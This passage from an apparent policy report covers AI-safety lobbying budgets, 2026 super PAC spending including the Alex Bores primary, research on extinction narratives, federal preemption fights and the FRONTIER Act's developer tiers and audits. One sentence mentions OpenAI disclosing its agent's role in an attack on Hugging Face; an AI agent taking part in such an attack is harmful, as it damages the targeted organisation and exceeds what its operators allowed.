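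The companies did not act as though every frontier rule would help them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license advanced AI, but in 2025 his company tried to narrow SB 53. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework, Goldman reports. Kwon described this as harmonising standards, but OpenAI still wanted less regulation than Encode did. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called it "a convenient line" for accelerationists to treat the safety debate as one company's commercial tactic. Anthropic might still gain from rules it supports, but people were worrying about dangerous AI long before the company had products to protect.

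### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would focus on AI only briefly. "If you only have one shot, what do you do?" he asked. If lawmakers used that chance to address extinction, they would have none left for biased hiring software. A *Nature* editorial similarly told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public debate handles risk. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and AI's other effects at the same time.

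Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its possible benefits. The researchers then compared how much participants worried about each kind of harm.

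The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias or misinformation. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. That fits poorly with Sacks's theory that donors created public distrust by warning about extinction, since one would then expect extinction to be the public's main fear.

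But Hoes and Gilardi tested the public, not congressional staff. A survey participant can worry about two dangers at once, while a legislative assistant who spends an afternoon on bioweapons cannot spend it on lending algorithms, and committees have a limited number of hearing days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but describes the effect on institutions, funding and regulators' attention as unresolved. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make existing harms less visible.

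An equivalent test for Congress would have to measure how offices spend their time. For example, researchers could count an office's hearings, bills and staff hours on present harms before and after it took a Horizon fellow, and compare them with those of similar offices that had none. The legislative record offers weaker evidence, but it does suggest that concern about extinction hasn't displaced work on present harms. By mid-2026 Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with deepfake pornography, but had not put frontier testing into law. The act does nothing, however, about the bias and privacy problems that worried Raji.

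### Why funding cannot settle whether the risk is real

Showing who funded a warning about AI doesn't show that AI is safe. Whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon depends on what the model can do and what else the attacker needs, regardless of who funded the warning. Adelstein made a similar point to Roytburg, that a serious risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it.

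Funding does affect how much a staffer should learn from an advocate's word alone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this precise:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (chance the speaker would say it if it were true ÷ chance they would say it if it were false)

Someone who is paid to repeat a warning regardless of the facts is equally likely to give it whether the danger is real or not, so the fraction is 1. A staffer who gave the danger one chance in ten should neither raise nor lower that estimate after hearing the warning. Sacks's argument would require a fraction below 1, which would mean that advocates are more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones.

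The same reasoning applies to advocates on the other side. The New York Times reported that Nvidia could sell as much as $50 billion of AI chips to China in a year, so it had a strong reason to oppose export limits whether or not they were wise. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned policymakers not to let "science fiction" fears determine AI policy. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his reassurance is no better evidence than a warning from someone paid to give it.

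Donors can also skew a body of research without making any single study less accurate. When a foundation funds research on catastrophes, more reports about catastrophes appear, and a staffer who judges a danger by the number of reports may overestimate it. The best protection is evidence that the donors had no part in producing. OpenAI's disclosure of its agent's role in the Hugging Face attack is useful here because OpenAI had spent the previous year in conflict with safety groups and had little to gain from supporting their argument.

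### Effects on access and donations

Nobody has shown how the doomer label affected safety groups' access to Congress. Lawmakers dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence legislation, but opposition from the White House or Huang could explain that without the label. White House officials had urged Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Huang had also argued against it in person with President Trump shortly before lawmakers removed it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Banks, the bill's Republican sponsor, kept defending it after Nvidia's attack.

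The label may have had less visible effects. A Republican aide might have declined a meeting to avoid criticism from Sacks, or a senator might have taken a Horizon fellow off an AI bill, but both examples are conjecture. ControlAI reported meetings with more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, four months after Sacks's post, so safety groups could evidently still get meetings. But some of those meetings took place before the post, and ControlAI did not compare its success rate from month to month.

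The effect on donations is just as uncertain. One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that press coverage had made donors wary. But the appeal came out in May 2025, before Nvidia and Sacks made their remarks, so any such effect would have come from earlier coverage such as Bordelon's. Green-Lowe gave other reasons for donors' refusals. Donors also sometimes respond to attacks by giving more.

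The costs of the subpoenas are easier to document. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved the group thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston told Field that every insurer he approached refused to cover the Midas Project's legal costs, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

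## Lobbying budgets and election spending on both sides

Companies that build AI, or sell the chips it runs on, spend far more on federal lobbying than safety groups do. But in the 2026 elections, committees that wanted stricter rules spent about as much as committees that wanted lighter ones, and both sides relied heavily on money from the technology industry.

### Federal lobbying, period by period

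The Center for AI Policy reported $483,720 in federal lobbying between late 2023 and March 2025, according to Legis1, a website that summarises disclosure reports. The same page lists reports worth $531,720 for one of the group's lobbyists, Katherine Forscey, which is more than the group's total. Figures for individual lobbyists are misleading because a report can name several people but gives only one sum, and Legis1 seems to count the full sum for each of them. Adding up the figures for the group's three lobbyists would give $1.37 million, nearly three times the group's total.

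That still doesn't explain how Forscey's eight reports could add up to more than the group's nine. The difference is exactly $48,000, so Legis1 may have counted a report for her that it left out of the group's total, such as an earlier version of a report the group later corrected. The group's total is the safer figure, and it averages about $80,000 a quarter.

The group reported $77,591 in lobbying expenses in the first quarter of 2025. Its team of ten cost about $400,000 a quarter at the time, so less than a fifth of its budget counted as lobbying. Much of the rest presumably paid for panels, research and opinion articles.

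Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had more money than the Center for AI Policy. Its report for the third quarter of 2024 disclosed $230,000 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024), almost half of what the Center for AI Policy reported in its entire existence. ARI's two lobbyists were a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee. Part of their work concerned AI in the spending bill that funds NIST. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying that year, or about $6 million a quarter, which is 26 times what ARI disclosed for the third quarter.

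AI developers were still fairly small lobbying clients in 2025, but their spending grew quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures relayed in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all set quarterly records between July and September. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic spent $5.64 million and OpenAI $3.75 million. Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, but Nvidia spent slightly more in the third.

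| Period | Organisation | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | $230,000 |
| Average quarter of 2024 | Meta | $6 million |
| First quarter of 2025 | Center for AI Policy | $77,591 |
| First half of 2026 | OpenAI | $2.22 million |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic | $3.53 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | $1.53 million |
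| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | $2.11 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nvidia | $2.15 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | $5.9 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying, slightly more than the other three companies' combined $5.79 million. The table covers only part of each side because it leaves out Encode, NetChoice and Andreessen Horowitz, which also lobby Congress.

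POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, well above the total in the companies' own reports. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two used the definition in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies harder to compare, but they can't explain why the same three reports would have two different totals. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms, which would count some money twice because a company's own report normally includes what it pays those firms.

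### What the company totals include

The company figures all include spending on issues other than frontier AI rules. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for the electricity they use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. OpenAI lobbied on copyright as well as safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for frontier models. Nvidia also lobbied on 6G networks and quantum computing. Meta has even more interests unrelated to frontier AI, such as privacy and advertising.

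Companies don't have to break down their lobbying spending by subject. If Meta devoted a tenth of its third-quarter lobbying spending to frontier AI, that would be $590,000, but a hundredth would be $59,000, less than the Center for AI Policy spent in early 2025. The center described its purpose in almost every filing as reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Comparing totals therefore exaggerates the gap between the two sides' spending on frontier rules, but the reports don't show by how much.

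Trade associations add to the companies' own lobbying. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. Even if only a small part of that concerned AI, these organisations can keep specialists in Washington permanently. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, had two lobbyists when it ran out of money.

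### How spending in one race can influence many members

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The AI committees followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules and helped friendly ones in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the AI networks as a new version of Fairshake's model.

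Such a campaign is also meant to influence politicians outside the race. A member who sees a colleague lose after supporting regulation may decide that supporting a similar bill isn't worth the risk. The group's advertisements can use whatever issue hurts the candidate most, because the group doesn't need to persuade voters about its policy. It also doesn't need to spend money in every district, as long as members can't tell who will be targeted next.

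The threat of election spending against a member of Congress has limits, because few groups can afford to carry it out often. Leading the Future, the largest committee network opposed to strict AI rules, spent about $8 million against one candidate and at least $54 million overall. That $54 million would have paid for fewer than seven campaigns of that size. Members could also conclude that a targeted colleague lost for other reasons.

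### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main donors, who together gave $125 million, are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's two founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A later affiliate, Building the Future, promotes data centres, and Build American AI runs the network's issue campaigns.

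Its rival, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group that favours stricter rules. ARI co-founder Brad Carson heads the group, which funds three committees: Jobs and Democracy for Democratic candidates, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First. By the end of June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the other network's attacks.

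Meta also has its own super PACs, including the American Technology Excellence Project, but it set them up mainly to influence state elections, so they matter less to members of Congress.

Both networks adapted their advertisements to the voters in each district. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about President Trump. Voters who saw these advertisements learned nothing about either network's AI policy, although the candidates would have known who was helping them.

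Neither network fully disclosed its finances. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs, even though the group lists transparency among its main policy aims for AI companies. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 under his own name, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Leading the Future named its donors but obscured where some of the money went. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

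### The campaign over Alex Bores

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. In 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for a safe House seat in Manhattan. He wanted Congress to require independent safety tests for frontier models and to prepare for a possible emergency shutdown of AI development. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that he was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed and concludes that the group was trying to make an example of him.

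*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future gave a different reason for targeting Bores: it supported AI regulation but thought Congress should take the lead. This explanation fits the group's wish for national rules but not its choice of target, because Bores could have worked on such rules in Congress.

The attack advertisements barely mentioned any of this. Think Big focused on Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works with the US immigration agency, ICE. It accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations", according to *The Influence Machine*, an essay on the network. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors. Bores said he had left the company over its immigration work. Other advertisements criticised him for taking donations from Palantir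 employees and for having support from rival super PACs.

| Committee | Main backers | Position on Bores | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First Action | For | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Crypto executive Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic | For | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with ties to effective altruism or AI safety | For | $2.5 million |

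These are Transformer's figures from just after the primary. Bloomberg later put Public First's share at $15 million (*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, reprinted in NDTV Profit). Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two main networks, which fits the lower figure better.

On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 percent to 35. The retiring congressman and the governor supported Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million helping him. Leading the Future's $8 million brought the total on Lasher's side to about $18 million, close to the $19 million that AI safety committees spent on Bores. AI industry money therefore did not overwhelm Bores, and he did not have a large financial advantage either.

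Nobody can tell how many votes Bores lost because of the attacks. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November to 31 percent on the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll. In the May polls, he either trailed by four points or less or was ahead. The attacks brought him national publicity and many new donors, but he might have gained ground anyway as voters got to know him. Bores said the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

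Some advisers seem to have drawn the lesson Leading the Future wanted. *The Influence Machine* cites an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, whose Washington sources said advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. This evidence is third-hand, comes from unnamed people, and doesn't show how many members listened. Transformer's conclusion was milder: AI safety was not yet a winning issue, but opposing the industry might not be disastrous.

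Leading the Future kept the RAISE Act's sponsor out of Congress, but the winner, Lasher, did not share its views. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He also supported a national moratorium on data-centre construction.

The network also lost support because of the victory. Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

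### Final spending and results

Leading the Future initially announced $140 million in commitments. It spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, while Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit. Committees were still filing reports in early December, so both totals could change slightly. For comparison, Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees.

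The two totals may not cover the same kinds of spending. Koltai found that, by early November, federal filings showed Public First Action had transferred about $24 million to its three super PACs. Its $63 million total must therefore include a lot of late spending or activities that these filings don't record, such as the 501(c)(4) group's own advertising. Leading the Future's total also seems to include more than congressional races. By 26 October it had spent about $35 million on primaries and general election contests, and it separately spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican who became Florida's governor-elect. Donalds later supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

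Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published its article. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. The difference is weak evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future mostly chose candidates in safe seats, many without much of a record on AI. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

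Most of the riskier candidates Leading the Future backed lost. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who unexpectedly lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Two Republican House candidates it supported with more than $500,000 also lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law.

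Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of the industry, also targeted candidates, spending more than $1 million on campaigns against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint. Both lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Members of Congress therefore had reason to fear attacks from the industry or its critics, but public opinion probably worried them more. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

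### Anthropic as donor and developer

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, and barred its use in elections. The Los Angeles Times incorrectly described the recipient as a rival super PAC. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction after many observers had assumed the money would pay for political advertisements. In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million on the same terms, bringing its total to $40 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC network.

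The restriction is real, but its effect is easy to overestimate because other donors' money becomes available for elections if Anthropic pays for public education. Public First Action had raised more than $60 million from other sources by the end of June, almost enough to cover its reported spending on the midterms. The confusion may also have helped the group, because politicians who expected Anthropic's millions to support safety candidates had a reason to take the network seriously before it spent anything.

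When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, it said its policies were not self-serving, since effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like it. That is partly true. In July it went further and called for governments to be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, a power they could use against Anthropic's own products.

Some of Anthropic's other aims would clearly help its business. Anthropic (2026) wants tighter controls on chip exports and on "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a more advanced model. Both would hold back Chinese rivals. Disclosure rules would also cost Anthropic less than a developer that has not yet written a safety framework. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) accordingly counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", alongside OpenAI and the founders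 of Andreessen Horowitz. The center calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's spending contradicts this, but his claim is more accurate for lobbying by organisations that don't sell AI. Without Anthropic, the published lobbying figures for safety groups are in the tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a quarter. If Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying is counted on the safety side, that side spent more than OpenAI.

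Carson's two roles create a more immediate problem for congressional offices. He testified to the Senate for ARI in March, a month after Anthropic first donated to the other group he leads. This does not mean Anthropic paid for his testimony or funds ARI, but a staffer who asks ARI for an independent opinion of a bill Anthropic supports should know about the connection.

### What money buys

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get better meetings. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom lived in the district and had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices were told that the visitors were local campaign donors, while the others were told only that they were local constituents.

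Senior policymakers made themselves available in about 19 percent of the offices that knew the visitors were donors, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of the rest. Because chance determined which offices knew, the difference is good evidence that mentioning donations increased access to senior policymakers. But such meetings were rare in both groups, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

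The experiment suggests that a network's donors could meet with a chief of staff while PauseAI's volunteers would see a junior aide. It measured access, so it can't show whether a meeting changed anyone's vote. The visitors were ordinary local donors, and a member might respond differently to a super PAC that has spent $500,000 on their race. The member might be more willing to meet its donors, or might avoid them to prevent bad publicity.

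*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a much broader study by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, found little connection between money and results. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 randomly selected issues and followed each issue from 1999 to 2002. The side with more lobbying money won only about half the time. On roughly 60 percent of the issues, policy did not change.

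The researchers found two main reasons. Opposing coalitions often both included wealthy organisations, so their resources partly cancelled out. Existing policy also reflected earlier struggles over power, which made it hard for even a well-funded group to change. The study may understate the influence of money, because it covered issues that lobbyists were already working on and would miss proposals that no member dared to introduce. It also predates super PACs, which began in 2010.

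Both findings apply to frontier AI. Anthropic's support gives the safety coalition a wealthy member, much like those in Baumgartner and colleagues' study. Safety groups want Congress to pass binding federal rules, and the industry wants it to preempt state laws. Each side can therefore use its money to block the other, which is easier than passing its own bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats had won 56 seats, so they would need four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported a bill. Leading the Future could try to keep Republicans from joining them, or persuade a few Democrats to hold out.

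## What Congress did while the two sides lobbied

By December 2026 Congress had not placed binding safety duties on frontier AI developers, and it had twice declined to stop states from imposing their own. A search found no 2026 survey of congressional staff on AI risk, so the best evidence of each side's influence is what members said, sponsored and voted for. The lobbyists' influence is hard to separate from that of new models, public incidents and an election, which were also changing members' minds.

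### From alarm to demands for evidence, 2023–24

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that cutting-edge AI had "freaked" him out and called for regulation to prevent several frightening scenarios. By May 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and wanted more evidence before legislating. He told Politico that perhaps people should be scared of frontier models, but that he could not support a law until someone identified the specific danger it was meant to prevent.

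The task force's chair, California Republican Jay Obernolte, told Politico that requiring licences for frontier AI would be "the wrong path". He accepted that AI could do serious damage, but he did not think the damage would involve "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

Politico linked this cooler mood to a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. Obernolte spoke to Politico after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

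The timing fits the idea that lobbying worked, but there are other explanations. Lieu was asking what any legislator has to ask to turn a general fear into a bill, and safety advocates had given him little help in 2023. Akash, for example, had no draft legislation to offer. The Center for AI Policy published a bill in 2024, but no bill could show that the danger was real. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and needed lobbyists less than most members. He made his remarks after talking to IBM, so they don't show what he had thought before. Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict that IBM sought him out because he already had doubts.

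Two official documents from 2024 reflect the same caution. In May, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap for AI policy after a series of forums that included one on "doomsday scenarios". They proposed $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left most regulation to the Senate's committees. In December, the House task force recommended regulating AI incrementally, with existing agencies responsible for its use in their own fields.

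Jason Green-Lowe's complaint that Congress dismissed existential risk in footnotes is too harsh on the senators. In the body of the roadmap, they asked committees to assess the likelihood and danger of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But they proposed no duty on developers to prevent that danger. The complaint fits the House report's overall approach better, since loss of control does not fall within any one agency's field.

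In April 2026 Lieu and Obernolte introduced a bill based on the House report's recommendations, according to CNA's *US lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills*. The bill supported AI research, technical standards and education, and offered companies a tax break for training employees in cybersecurity. It left out the task force's more divisive subjects, such as the use of AI in decisions about housing and jobs.

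Congress avoided licensing, as IBM and its allies had wanted. This is weak evidence that their campaign caused the outcome, because Congress doesn't act on most issues in most years.

### The vote on the moratorium

In 2025 the industry asked Congress for something new, a harder test of its influence. Republicans tried to use a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz's version would have taken federal funding from states that kept enforcing them, according to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. NetChoice and CCIA supported the moratorium, while Encode, ARI and many other groups opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn that removed the moratorium from the bill.

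Frontier risk had little to do with this result. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, so senators were mainly protecting laws on other subjects. Blackburn had written about harm to children. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that the consumer group Public Citizen credited the proposal's defeat to members of both parties, social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and child-protection groups. Public Citizen did not name organisations concerned with extinction.

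Child safety and states' rights are hard to separate, because the argument for states' rights was largely that states were protecting children while Congress did nothing. The administration's later behaviour suggests it considered child safety the bigger obstacle. When it tried to restrict state laws by executive order that December, David Sacks promised to leave child-safety laws alone but made no similar promise about frontier AI laws.

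Senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. By September, Butler reports, he was calling the idea "not at all dead". In November President Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

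Encode and ARI deserve some of the credit for the vote, since they helped organise the letters that senators received. But they won as part of a much larger alliance, with an argument that most of their allies would have made without them. The industry lost badly despite having far more lobbyists, but this does not show that senators believed AI might escape control.

### The executive order and the White House framework

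Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers of both parties objected. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states".

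DeSantis was right that an order cannot repeal a state law. It can start lawsuits and put conditions on money, but only Congress or a court can remove the law. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department's review and related work at two other agencies then stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The administration had more immediate success in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, had proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that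 Fiefia still went on to beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary, by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

The White House framework of 20 March 2026 is a four-page set of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. It favors existing agencies over a new regulator, recommends focusing enforcement on demonstrable harms, and opposes state laws on model development. NetChoice and Andreessen Horowitz had asked for much the same. Their lobbying may have shaped the wording, but it seems to have helped allies more than it persuaded opponents, because many of Trump's advisers already shared these opinions. Sacks, for instance, came to the White House from venture capital.

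### The June draft: federal duties in exchange for preemption

By spring 2026 the industry had reason to accept some regulation in exchange for preemption. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets," because states kept passing laws that Congress would have to displace. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) quotes him and reports that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for a single federal standard.

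On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would give companies a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulated AI development, and give safety groups binding federal duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay licensed auditors to check it. The draft also covered incident reports and whistleblower protections.

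The auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have overseen them and received $300 million over three years. But the transparency and auditing duties would have expired after three years along with the block on state laws, unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Safety groups were therefore being offered temporary federal rules in exchange for a temporary block on state laws, and would have had to win the same fight again around 2029.

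The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives examples of what states would have lost under the draft. One California law requires model developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. The draft would have replaced it with reporting by frontier developers only, which would have exempted start-ups and open-source projects. Another California law requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced that requirement with voluntary standards.

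Two trade associations, ITI and the Business Software Alliance, supported the draft. Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO (the largest federation of American unions) and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states criticised its preemption of state laws. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Lieu had asked in 2024 for a specific harm to legislate against, and the draft named several. But his rejection doesn't show that he opposes frontier rules, because the draft asked Democrats to give up state laws in return.

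In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, and the sponsors' next version included both.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. They had split the June draft into several bills so that fewer committees would have to approve each one, and this bill took most of the frontier safety provisions. It sorts developers into three tiers:

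- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A *large* frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the government.
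- A *very large* frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also pay a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

This partly satisfies both sides. The June draft counted only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could have escaped its main duties. The July bill would cover such a laboratory. A start-up that builds products on another company's model would have no duties, which removes most of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about small companies.

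The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also makes a less obvious concession to industry. It lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Officials must consider improvements in algorithms and chips when they set the thresholds. But if better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, covering it would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could set. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill instead made rules easier to tighten than to loosen.

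### Audits and the standard for passing them

Under the bill, a third party would audit each year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, and a licensed verification organisation would continuously assess whether a very large developer's framework is good enough. The continuous assessment addresses the objection that a company can pass an audit by following a weak framework. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework, but developers would choose their own risk thresholds.

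The verification organisations would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had already found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This rule would give an assessor paid by the developer as much reason to put its doubts in writing as to be lenient.

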